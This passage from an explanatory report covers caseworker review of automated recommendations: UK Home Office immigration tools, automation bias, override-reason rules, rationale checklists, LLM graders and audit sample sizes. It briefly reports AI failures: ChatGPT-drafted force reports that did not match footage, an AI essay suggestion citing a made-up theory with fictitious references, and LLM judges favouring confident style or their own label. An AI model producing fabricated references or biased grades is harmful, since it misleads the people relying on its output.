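The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommends whether a migrant on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. According to Privacy International, reviewers can only accept or reject its recommendation. The tool can also generate a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag. Privacy International argues that this score seems to amount to a solely automated decision.

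Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* raises several legal issues beyond the missing reasons, including a lack of transparency, an unclear legal basis and excessive use of data. On human review, the group argues that the Home Office may in some cases be making solely automated decisions in breach of Article 22(1) of the UK GDPR, an article that was still in force when the group complained.

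In a freedom of information dispute recorded in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office had already said that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the department encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It added that IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should prioritise, not whether to grant or refuse an application or bail.

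The Home Office also pointed out that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. Rejecting requires a reason, while accepting requires a click and later data entry, so accepting may not be quicker overall. But if someone else enters the action, or if staff treat the entry as a formality, accepting is still easier for the caseworker who reviews the recommendation.

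In that dispute, the ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, not whether the human review met data protection law. It ruled nine months before Privacy International's complaint.

The ICO does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), an October 2026 report for the Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the tools that the immigration system was trialling or using.

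The ICO reprimanded the Home Office on 25 November 2026 over Helios, a separate system that holds information for border checks. The case is relevant because staff had trouble reporting errors in the system. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a dedicated team had corrected errors in real time before Helios replaced the old system in October 2024. Helios users could not amend records themselves and had no dedicated way to report errors. The Home Office also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

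In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. The Home Office acknowledged that staff may not have reported other errors because they did not know how. A low number of objections, or a low override rate, can therefore mean that objecting is difficult.

The design of IPIC gives a plausible reason to expect caseworkers to accept too many recommendations, but it can't show how many. To find out, the Home Office would have to change the rule for some caseworkers and compare their rejection rates with those of colleagues who handle similar cases.

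### Laboratory evidence

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave participants a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine blindly) than those who were not accountable.

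This result supports asking reviewers to explain their decisions, but it does not support asking only when they disagree, because the participants were answerable for their performance whether or not they followed the aid. A caseworker who must explain only overrides can avoid explaining by agreeing.

In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under particular conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must know that they will have to explain it. Their audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how the decision was reached. People must also not know which answer the audience prefers, because otherwise they tend to adopt it.

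A rule that requires reasons only for overrides fits that last condition poorly. Staff may infer that managers see accepting a decision as normal and overriding it as something that needs an excuse, as some staff at Poland's job centres apparently did.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a burden much like the one in the benefits office. In their randomised experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task, and some had to correct the suggestions they marked as wrong. This requirement reduced their engagement and made them more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. Writing a correction is different from writing a reason, but both add work only when a reviewer disagrees.

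These findings all come from choices made in a laboratory or online. The participants had no caseload, no manager and no claimant who might appeal, so the effects may be larger or smaller in an office.

### Evidence from real decisions

The best evidence from real work comes from medicine. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, studied 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. In some of them, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that did not call for one were asked to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, a note that they had given no justification appeared instead. Clinicians who cancelled the antibiotic did not have to give a reason.

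Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits at practices with this requirement, and from 24.1% to 13.1% at practices with none of the interventions. The requirement therefore accounted for a fall of about seven percentage points. The researchers wanted this effect, because the option that needed no explanation was nearly always the better one. An office that asks for reasons only on overrides should expect the requirement to push people toward agreeing with its software, even when the software is wrong.

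The trial could not separate the effort of typing from the discomfort of leaving a weak excuse where colleagues could read it. The difference matters for the benefits office because a shorter form would reduce the effort but not the discomfort.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) measured real responses to an alert that was very hard to override, in a randomised trial reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert warned against combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Clinicians who got it dropped the order in 57.2% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients in the alert group had waited too long for a drug they needed.

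In those four cases, the clinician should have been able to override the alert quickly. The trial shows that a barrier to overriding can harm people when the recommendation does not fit the case. Because it compared an alert that was difficult to override with no such alert, it does not show how much of the change came from the difficulty.

None of these experiments compared asking for reasons only on overrides with asking for them on every decision. Together they make it likely that asking only on overrides increases agreement, but the benefits office can't use them to estimate by how much.

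### Comparing the remedies

The office could reduce the gap by making acceptances slower to record or overrides quicker. The table applies the earlier formula to several rules, with *B* still at 20 minutes. The hours are based on caseworkers continuing to accept 19,600 recommendations a quarter.

| Rule | Time spent explaining acceptances | How sure a caseworker must be to override |
|---|---|---|
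| Six-minute reason for overrides only | None | 65% |
| Six-minute reason for overrides, half-minute code for acceptances | 163 hours | 64% |
| Six-minute reason for every decision | 1,960 hours | 50% |
| Six-minute reason for overrides and for a random 10% of acceptances, picked after the decision | 196 hours | 64% |
| Six-minute reason for overrides and for every decision in a random 10% of cases, announced beforehand | 196 hours | 50% in those cases, 65% in the rest |
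| Two-minute reason for overrides only | None | 55% |

Requiring a full reason for every acceptance removes the difference in effort between agreeing and disagreeing, but it would occupy about four full-time caseworkers for a quarter. It could also make the reviews worse. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

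The workshops did not test a rule about reasons. But if checking every output already frustrates reviewers, having to write about each one would probably frustrate them more, and the Saudi hospitals showed that tired staff can enter uninformative reasons. A code that takes half a minute to enter is more realistic, though it barely reduces the incentive to agree. It is useful mainly because it gives an auditor some record of why the caseworker agreed.

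Shortening the override form does more to reduce the incentive to agree, and it takes no extra staff time. The software can fill in the case number, the recommendation and the version of the rules, so the caseworker writes only the facts the software missed.

### Reasons for a random share

Asking for reasons on a random tenth of acceptances takes a tenth of the time needed to ask for them on all acceptances. If the software picks the cases after the decision, accepting a recommendation adds an average of only 36 seconds to a caseworker's work. Overriding one still adds six minutes, so the incentive to accept hardly changes.

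It is better to announce that a case has been chosen when the caseworker opens it. The caseworker then has to write a reason whether they agree or disagree, so agreeing saves no work. This also meets Lerner and Tetlock's condition that people should know they will have to explain an opinion before they form it.

The random choice would also let the office test the objection on its own staff. Suppose caseworkers override 70 of the 2,000 chosen cases (3.5%) and 360 of the other 18,000 (2%). Chance would very rarely produce so large a gap, so the office could conclude that the one-sided rule suppresses overrides. The gap would not show whether the additional overrides were correct, and some of it might come from caseworkers reading more carefully when they know they must give a reason. An auditor's sample of acceptances can't replace this comparison because it is drawn after the decisions are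 made.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The office could also hide the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded a decision. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the order of these steps in two experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants judged whether defendants were guilty, and saw advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgement. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it first. These were again laboratory choices, by people who were not judges.

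Overriding a recommendation still takes extra work when caseworkers record their own judgement before seeing it. A caseworker who first decides to continue a payment, and then sees a recommendation to stop it, can avoid six minutes of writing by going along with it. However, the record would show that the caseworker had changed their mind.

The office could therefore ask for a reason whenever the caseworker's first judgement differs from the recommendation, whatever the final decision. In those cases, accepting the recommendation would take as long to explain as overriding it. If this happened in 900 cases a quarter, writing the reasons would take 90 hours at six minutes each, far less than explaining every acceptance.

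The prior judgement itself is the larger burden. If it added two minutes to each of the 20,000 reviews, it would take 667 hours a quarter. Caseworkers might also learn to guess the software's recommendation and enter it as their own view to avoid having to explain a difference. The office could limit the extra work by hiding the recommendation only for serious decisions, such as stopping a payment, or for a random share of cases.

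This remedy would be harder to apply to IPIC, because every case on a caseworker's list has already met the tool's criteria. The Home Office could still show the file without the recommended action and ask the caseworker what should happen next, if anything. It would also have to include some cases that the tool had not selected, so that caseworkers couldn't tell from the list which ones it had.

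## How does an auditor judge whether a rationale is complete?

Two auditors can read the same rationale and disagree about whether it is complete, because they expect different things from it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that received 1, 7 and 8 marks from three examiners. The examiner who gave 1 objected that the candidate had not named the decisive provision of the law, while the one who gave 7 thought the answer implied it.

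Before anyone starts grading, an organisation should settle questions such as whether a caseworker in the benefits office must state which wage is wrong, or whether the auditor may work it out from the payslip in the file.

### A checklist with seven items

The checklist below turns completeness into seven yes-or-no questions. A rationale is complete only if it passes all of them.

| Item | Passes if | Example of a failure |
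|---|---|---|
| 1. A reason is present | The code or text gives a ground for the decision | "Payment should continue" |
| 2. It is specific to the case | It contains a detail that would not fit most other files | "All circumstances considered" |
| 3. It names the deciding fact | It states what the software missed or gave the wrong weight | "The data is wrong" |
| 4. It points to evidence | It names a document, and that document is in the file | "See file" |
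| 5. It fits a permitted ground | The ground is on the office's list | "The claimant seemed honest" |
| 6. The right person approved it | The approver had authority over this type of decision | The caseworker approved their own override |
| 7. The caseworker wrote it at the time | The system logged the text before the decision took effect | Text added after the claimant appealed |

Item 1 excludes text that only repeats the decision. In the online discussion *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, one contributor calls a rationale that records only the conclusion "a label". For item 2, the auditor can cover the claim number and ask whether the text could belong to another claim. If the office also grades acceptances, item 3 needs different wording, such as "states the fact that confirms the recommendation".

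An auditor can settle items 6 and 7 from the system's log, but not the others. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log can show that nobody altered a record but still not establish the fact that matters legally.

### Three rationales graded

Take again the claim where the software recommended stopping the payment because an income of €2,310 was over the limit. Suppose three caseworkers each override this recommendation, and a team leader approves each override that day. The caseworkers write:

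- **A:** "Disagree."
- **B:** "Source data appears incorrect. Evidence reviewed and payment should continue."
- **C:** "The payroll feed counts the August wage twice. The payslip of 31 August and the August bank statement show one payment of €1,155, which is under the limit."

| Item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reason present | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Specific | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Deciding fact | No | No | Yes |
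| 4. Evidence | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Permitted ground | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Right approver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Written at the time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Items passed | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Rationale B passes four of the seven items although it would fit any claim with a data error. Caseworker B needs to say which data was wrong and which document proves it. An average score across many files would make stock phrases like this one look better than they are. Such phrases can be very common, as Masud and colleagues found with the "take precautions" codes in Alabama. The office should report the share of rationales that pass all seven items, and the pass rate for each item so that managers know what to fix.

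### Complete but wrong

If the bank statement in the file showed two payments of €1,155, Rationale C would still be complete, but the software would have been right. The caseworker who wrote "disagree" may still have made the correct decision.

Clinicians had the same difficulty separating completeness from correctness when they graded replies to prostate cancer patients for Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*. A reply could address everything the patient had asked but recommend the wrong drug, or be accurate but leave something out. The clinicians discussed whether a high mark for completeness should imply a high mark for correctness, and developed a shared rubric to distinguish the two.

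An auditor should record separately whether the rationale is complete, whether the file supports it, and whether the decision was right. The auditor should probably grade completeness first, using only the record and a list of the documents in the file, because an auditor who already knows that the caseworker was right may be tempted to fill in what the rationale leaves out.

A specific reason can also miss the deciding fact. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) asked students to explain why they accepted or rejected AI suggestions for improving an essay. One suggestion cited a theory that was made up or misapplied, with fictitious references. Of the students who rejected it, 24 objected that the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Those 18 made the right decision without noticing the more serious problem.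 To apply item 3 properly, an auditor needs to know the case well enough to recognise the deciding fact.

Even a complete and accurate rationale may leave out what influenced the decision. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which judges decided an appeal against a conviction and explained their decision in a short paragraph. Sympathy for the defendant seemed to influence them, but none mentioned it. Some judges also reversed the conviction while giving reasons for upholding it. An auditor can catch that contradiction by comparing the text with the recorded decision, but this comparison does not reveal the unmentioned sympathy.

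### Double grading and Cohen's kappa

To check that the checklist works, two auditors grade the same rationales without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they grade 100 rationales from the benefits office:

| | Auditor 2: complete | Auditor 2: incomplete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1: complete | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Auditor 1: incomplete | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100, but they would have agreed on many by luck. Auditor 1 passes 70% and auditor 2 passes 65%, so if they had graded at random at those rates, both would have passed 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% and both would have failed 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5%. Chance alone would give 56% agreement. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

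κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.66

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, use a common scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and above 0.80 is almost perfect.

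Kappa can be low even when auditors agree nearly all the time. Suppose two auditors review 100 rationales. They both pass 92, both fail one, and disagree about seven, with auditor 1 passing four of those and auditor 2 passing the other three. They agree on 93%, but they would be expected to agree on 91.4% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.19. This is likely to happen with item 1 if nearly every file contains a reason. The office should therefore publish the four counts along with kappa.

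It should also calculate kappa for each item, because a good overall figure can hide a badly worded question. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a panel of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, graded responses alongside human raters. The overall kappa between the panel and the humans was 0.74, but it ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across individual criteria.

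A high kappa does not prove that the checklist is sensible. Two auditors who passed every rationale longer than 20 words would agree perfectly. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* acknowledges that agreement between its raters shows that they applied the criteria the same way, not that the criteria were valid, because one investigator wrote the criteria and the second rater only applied them. Somebody who did not write the office's checklist should therefore also review it.

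### A study design worth copying

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, show how to prepare graders. They examined 4,120 alerts about drugs and doses that could be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function, from the same Boston practices and years as the study by Slight and colleagues. Clinicians overrode 3,221 of them.

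A group of six physicians, pharmacists and nurses first wrote criteria for an appropriate override. Reviewers were to check the trend in the patient's kidney function over six months, look in the records for evidence supporting the clinician's stated reason, and then check the patient's earlier drugs, including any substitutes. The group revised the criteria after trying them on 50 randomly chosen overrides, and continued until agreement exceeded 90%.

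The researchers then sampled 300 overrides by clinicians who had received more than 20 of the alerts, taking 200 from the 25 clinicians who overrode most often and 100 from the rest. One researcher extracted the relevant facts from each patient's record, and a physician reviewed each case. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93, and they settled disagreements by discussion with a third reviewer. The researchers excluded 11 cases, including duplicates and prescriptions that the clinician later cancelled, and judged 85 of the remaining 289 overrides (29.4%) appropriate.

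The reviewers knew they might be reviewing frequent overriders, but not how often any particular clinician had overridden alerts. This matters because a reviewer who expects carelessness may read an ambiguous record less generously. The share of overrides that were appropriate was similar in the two groups, at 28.4% for the frequent overriders and 31.6% for the others.

The benefits office could copy the trial round, the second reviewer and the third reviewer for disputes. It could also hide caseworkers' names and mix the files so that auditors could not tell who overrides most. Both auditors should work from the original record. If the physician in Boston relied on the researcher's notes, for example, a fact missing from those notes could have misled both without lowering kappa.

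Cho and colleagues graded whether overrides were clinically justified, so their 29.4% figure does not directly measure completeness. But they found that clinicians often used the reason codes inaccurately. They suggest reviewing the reasons periodically, because clinicians may choose reasons more carefully if they know somebody reads them.

### Correcting for grader error

Graders make mistakes, and these do not usually cancel out. Sensitivity is the share of complete rationales that a grader passes, and specificity is the share of incomplete ones that the grader fails. The observed pass rate includes complete rationales that the grader correctly passed and incomplete ones passed by mistake:

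observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this 1978 formula for language models that grade text. The formula also works for human graders.

*Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* (Nogales, Denizon et al., 2026) provides realistic error rates. Two language models graded 79 patient records written by medical students, using a yes-or-no checklist of about 48 items. The better model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 59.5% against the professors' grades, which means it passed about four in ten of the items that the professors had failed.

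Suppose a grader with these error rates passes 280 of the benefits office's 400 override rationales, or 70%. The corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.595 − 1) / (0.942 + 0.595 − 1), or about 55%, so only about 220 of the rationales are probably complete.

However, the professors had made mistakes too. When three experienced professors re-examined the disagreements, they agreed with the model in 63.8% of them. Measured against the revised grades, the model's sensitivity was 98.0% and its specificity 83.3%, which would put the office's corrected rate at about 66%. That rate depends on the accuracy of the grades, and the revised figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the three professors could read its reasoning and did not re-examine items where it had agreed with the original grades.

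Grader error can also make the measured pass rate too low. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model marked 62.1% of answers to legal questions correct, while human raters marked 72.0% correct. The model had failed answers that were accurate but not detailed enough. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 96.8%, and with these values the formula gives the human figure. In general, a grader's errors raise a low pass rate and reduce a high one. Lee and colleagues show that with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above.

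To measure a grader's errors, the office needs a calibration sample, a set of rationales that a careful human panel has also graded. If the office had estimated the 94.2% from 100 complete rationales and the 59.5% from 100 incomplete ones, and treated the 400 overrides as a sample of its usual work, the 95% confidence interval around the 55% estimate would run from about 42% to 67%, a range that reporting 55% alone would hide.

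According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unreliable when a grader is little better than chance. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the correction's denominator is only 0.1, so a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. Retraining or replacing that grader would be better than correcting its results.

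### Language models as graders

A language model could grade all 400 rationales in minutes, and some studies find that agreement between models and people is about as high as agreement between people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 items and found that 27 matched human-level agreement (the average kappa between two humans was 0.80). *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found 66% to 96% agreement between models and experts, with a median of 83%.

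Models are best at checking whether something is present. Nolan and Burke had two models and a physician grade transcripts of 12 medical students interviewing actors who played patients. On 55 items about whether the student had obtained a particular piece of information, each model's kappa with the physician was 0.89. On 19 items about the student's diagnosis, plan and advice, the kappas were 0.62 and 0.64.

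In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between types of question. Four models graded 122 short case summaries and matched the experts more often on yes-or-no items than on items with three possible scores. The large models gave nearly the same scores when they repeated the task, but the best of them matched the experts on only 77% of scores.

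For the benefits office, this suggests that a model could check whether a rationale names a document, but checking whether it names the deciding fact is harder. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether a legal rationale was sufficient, and most set-ups reached only "fair" agreement with an expert (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4). The test covered only 30 documents, so these figures are rough.

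Agreement among several models cannot replace a calibration sample. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models agreed with one another about the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning much more than three human graders did, but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). That average is itself a poor standard because the humans agreed so little on comprehensiveness.

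Style can also influence a model's grades. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, rewrote 504 research papers in more and less confident language without changing the scientific content. Six models then reviewed the versions one at a time and consistently favoured the confident ones. A model grading the office's rationales might therefore grade "the payslip proves" above "the payslip appears to show", even when the doubt is justified. Narrow yes-or-no questions should reduce this bias, but the office could check for it by rewriting some of its own rationales in the same way.

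It is less clear whether models favour text written by models. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model strongly preferred machine-written stories to human ones even though the stories were unlabelled, and human graders did not. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed differences in style by having models grade sets of story constraints instead of prose. The models no longer preferred their own work, but they gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own. Hiding the author's identity is sensible, though it may not remove a preference for machine-like style.

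A person who confirms a model's grades is subject to the same risk of automation bias as the person who made the original decision. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten auditors who graded mental health records on 13 pass-or-fail items. After they began seeing a model's suggested grades and explanations, the average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but individual auditors' rates changed by anywhere from −35% to +35%. On an item about treatment plans, the pass rate fell substantially while auditors agreed with the model almost every time.

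The model may have helped the auditors notice things they had missed, or they may simply have followed it. The study had no independent set of correct grades to show which, and some of its authors work for the company that ran the audits. The average review time fell only slightly, from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes. At the least, the people who grade a calibration sample should not see the model's grades first, or the model will partly be checked against its own grades.

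Better models have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so the office should measure the error rates of the model it plans to use.

### Rationales drafted by a language model

A caseworker can also use a language model to write the rationale. Suppose the caseworker clicks "override" and a drafting tool produces rationale C from the file. The rationale passes all seven items, but the caseworker may never have opened the payslip. If the caseworker had clicked "accept", the same tool could have written that the payroll feed of 31 August shows €2,310, which is over the limit. An auditor could then tell from the text which button the caseworker clicked, but not whether they had considered the case.

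People already use language models to write assessments that are meant to be their own judgement. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of the expert reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, an AI conference, were almost entirely machine-written, although reviewers had good reason to hide this. In a comparison of 18,000 reviews, the machine-written ones gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones, and praised and criticised different things.

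A machine-written account can also be false. In November 2025 a US federal judge, Sara Ellis, criticised immigration agents for using ChatGPT to write reports on their use of force. According to The Independent's *Agents criticised for using ChatGPT for immigration reports*, an agent had asked ChatGPT to compile a report from a brief description and some images, and Ellis found discrepancies between official accounts and body-camera footage. She wrote that using ChatGPT "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" (Fortune, 2025).

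Letting a model write the reason may also remove one benefit of requiring it. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who had to justify each decision accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only had to choose. Both groups accepted sound suggestions about equally often. The researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from putting reasons into words or from spending longer on the task, but a caseworker who clicks "generate rationale" does neither. People who write their own reasons may still not think them through. Some students repeated the AI's arguments, and some pasted "Not really necessary" beside every flawed suggestion.

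Machine-written rationales may also be harder for a model to grade. In *BenGER* (2026), a model's scores for the correctness of German legal answers correlated with human scores at 0.76 when people had written the answers, but at 0.62 when models had. The office would therefore need a separate calibration sample for machine-drafted rationales, and would have to record which rationales were machine-drafted.

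Caseworkers should type the deciding fact and select the supporting document before a drafting tool produces any text. For example, a caseworker might enter "August wage counted twice" and select the payslip. This rule is better than banning drafting tools, because a ban would be hard to enforce and the tools can turn rough notes into a clear letter for the claimant. The system should keep the caseworker's note unchanged beside the finished draft, and the auditor should apply items 2 to 4 to the note. A caseworker could still copy the note from another chatbot, so the auditor should also ask some caseworkers to explain a recent decision using only the original file.

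## Which decisions should be sampled, and how many?

If an auditor needs ten minutes to grade one record against its file, grading all 20,000 of the benefits office's decisions in a quarter would take more than 3,300 hours. A sample takes far less time, but it may lead to a different conclusion than a full check would. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the UK version of an international auditing standard, describes two forms of this sampling risk, in which a sample makes a procedure look either more or less effective than it is. Auditors worry mainly about the first, because the second usually just leads to extra work.

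The office should settle three things before anyone draws a record:

- what counts as a defect, such as a rationale that fails any item on the auditor's checklist;
- the tolerable rate, which is the highest share of defective records it will accept;
- how confident it wants to be that the true rate is lower.

The ICO similarly asks organisations to document their sampling method, sample size and acceptable tolerance when they plan a test. An office that set its tolerance after seeing the results could always choose one it had met.

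### Defining the population and checking the log

The population is all the decisions the auditor wants to reach a conclusion about, such as every recommendation that caseworkers reviewed between July and September. The sampling frame is the list from which the auditor draws the sample. The two can differ, because the list may come from a log that leaves some decisions out.

Sampling from an incomplete list cannot reveal what is missing. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company audits, gives the example of a business that ships goods without recording the sales. An auditor can find those sales by starting from the shipping documents, but not by sampling the recorded sales.

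At the benefits office, the payment system serves the same purpose as the shipping documents, because it shows what happened to each claim. The auditor should match every final decision in it to an entry in the recommendation log. Suppose the log lists 400 overrides, but the payment system shows 430 cases where the outcome differed from the software's recommendation. In the other 30, caseworkers changed the payment directly and recorded no reason. Those 30 alone are 7% of all overrides. An auditor who sampled only from the log might find only complete rationales and conclude that fewer than 5% of overrides were defective.

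The comparison should use the software's first recommendation, because the last one can hide an input override. The researchers in Seoul found that logs can miss many other overrides too.

The rest of this section assumes that the log is complete and the office made 400 overrides.

### Why overrides need their own stratum

Overrides are only 2% of the office's decisions, so a simple random sample of 200 decisions would contain about four, with a 9% chance of one or none. Even if the auditor found four overrides, all with complete rationales, the defect rate among overrides could be as high as 53%, because at that rate a sample of four would still have no defects about 5% of the time.

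The auditor should split the decisions into strata, or subgroups, and sample each one separately. Overrides form one stratum and acceptances another. Reviewing 60 overrides takes the same effort as reviewing 60 records drawn from all decisions, and it gives a much better answer about overrides.

However, results from one stratum apply only to that stratum, according to IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's version of the same international standard. If 95% of override rationales are complete, an auditor still can't conclude anything about the 19,600 acceptances.

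Organisations with several offices must also decide whether to treat them as one population. Under *FAM Volume 1* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's manual for auditing federal agencies, the choice depends on how uniform the procedures are, whether local managers can change them, how much central oversight there is, and whether anyone needs a separate conclusion for each office.

### Drawing the records

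The simplest method is to number the 400 overrides and pick from them with a random number generator. The auditor should run the generator after the quarter has ended, because caseworkers who knew in advance which records the auditor would read could take more care over those. The auditor should also keep the generator's starting number (the "seed") so that somebody else can reproduce the draw.

IAASA compares several other methods. In systematic selection, the auditor picks a random starting point and then takes every nth record, such as every 50th. This works unless the list has a pattern that matches the interval. For example, if the software assigns claims to ten caseworkers in rotation, a sample of every 50th decision will cover only one caseworker. Block selection, such as taking every decision from one week in August, is rarely suitable because neighbouring records tend to be alike.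 In haphazard selection, the auditor picks records without a system while trying to avoid bias. IAASA rules this out for statistical sampling because the chance of picking each record is unknown.

Sampling by caseworker can also make a sample less informative than it looks. Suppose ten caseworkers each made 40 overrides, and the auditor picks six of the caseworkers and grades ten overrides from each. One caseworker's rationales tend to resemble each other, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if a caseworker's records are no more alike than anybody else's and 1 if they are all the same. With *m* records from each caseworker, the sample is worth its size divided by

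1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, and the 60 records give about as much information as 21 independent ones. The auditor could avoid the problem by drawing six overrides at random from each of the ten caseworkers. Six are too few to judge any one caseworker, but the 60 together represent the whole office.

Some sampled records will be impossible to grade. If a claimant withdrew the claim before the override took effect, there is no decision to check, and the auditor should draw a replacement. If the file is missing, the auditor should look for other evidence and, if there is none, count the record as defective. Otherwise, an office could improve its results by losing its worst files. The FRC and GAO both require missing files to be handled this way, and the PCAOB calls it the ordinary treatment.

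### How many records, if none should be defective?

Suppose the office sets a tolerable rate of 5% and expects to find no defects. If exactly 5% of rationales were incomplete, each random draw would have a 95% chance of being complete, and *n* draws in a row would all be complete with a probability of 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditor wants this probability to be no more than 5%. For a tolerable rate *p*, the sample size is therefore the smallest *n* for which

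(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

If the tolerable defect rate, *p*, is 5%, a sample of 58 records taken at that rate has a 5.1% chance of containing no defects. A sample of 59 has a 4.8% chance, so the auditor needs 59 records to bring the chance below 5%. If all 59 rationales are complete, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true defect rate is below 5%. Dividing 3 by the tolerable rate gives almost the same sample size, 60.

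| Tolerable rate | Records needed, with no defects |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

Published figures are close to these. In a PCAOB example, 60 records without a defect are enough for a tolerable rate of 5%. GAO lists 58 for the same rate at 95% confidence, one fewer than an exact calculation gives. For most tests of procedures, GAO uses 90% confidence and 45 records, because its auditors also get evidence from interviews, observation and checks on the accounts. A benefits office that has no other evidence about its rationales should probably use 95% confidence.

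The tolerable rate is a matter of judgement. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less when an auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when there is other evidence. It also points out that failing to follow a procedure does not always cause an error in the accounts. Similarly, a caseworker may have made the right decision but explained it badly, so the office could reasonably tolerate more incomplete rationales than wrong decisions.

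The drawback of a sample that allows no defects is that it often fails a good process. If only 2% of rationales were incomplete, the chance of finding no defects in 59 would be about 30%, so the office would fail 70% of the time. A larger sample can allow a few defects without raising the risk of passing a bad process:

| Defects allowed | Sample size at 90% confidence (GAO) | Sample size at 95% confidence |
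|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 | 78 | 93 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 |
| 3 | 132 | 153 |

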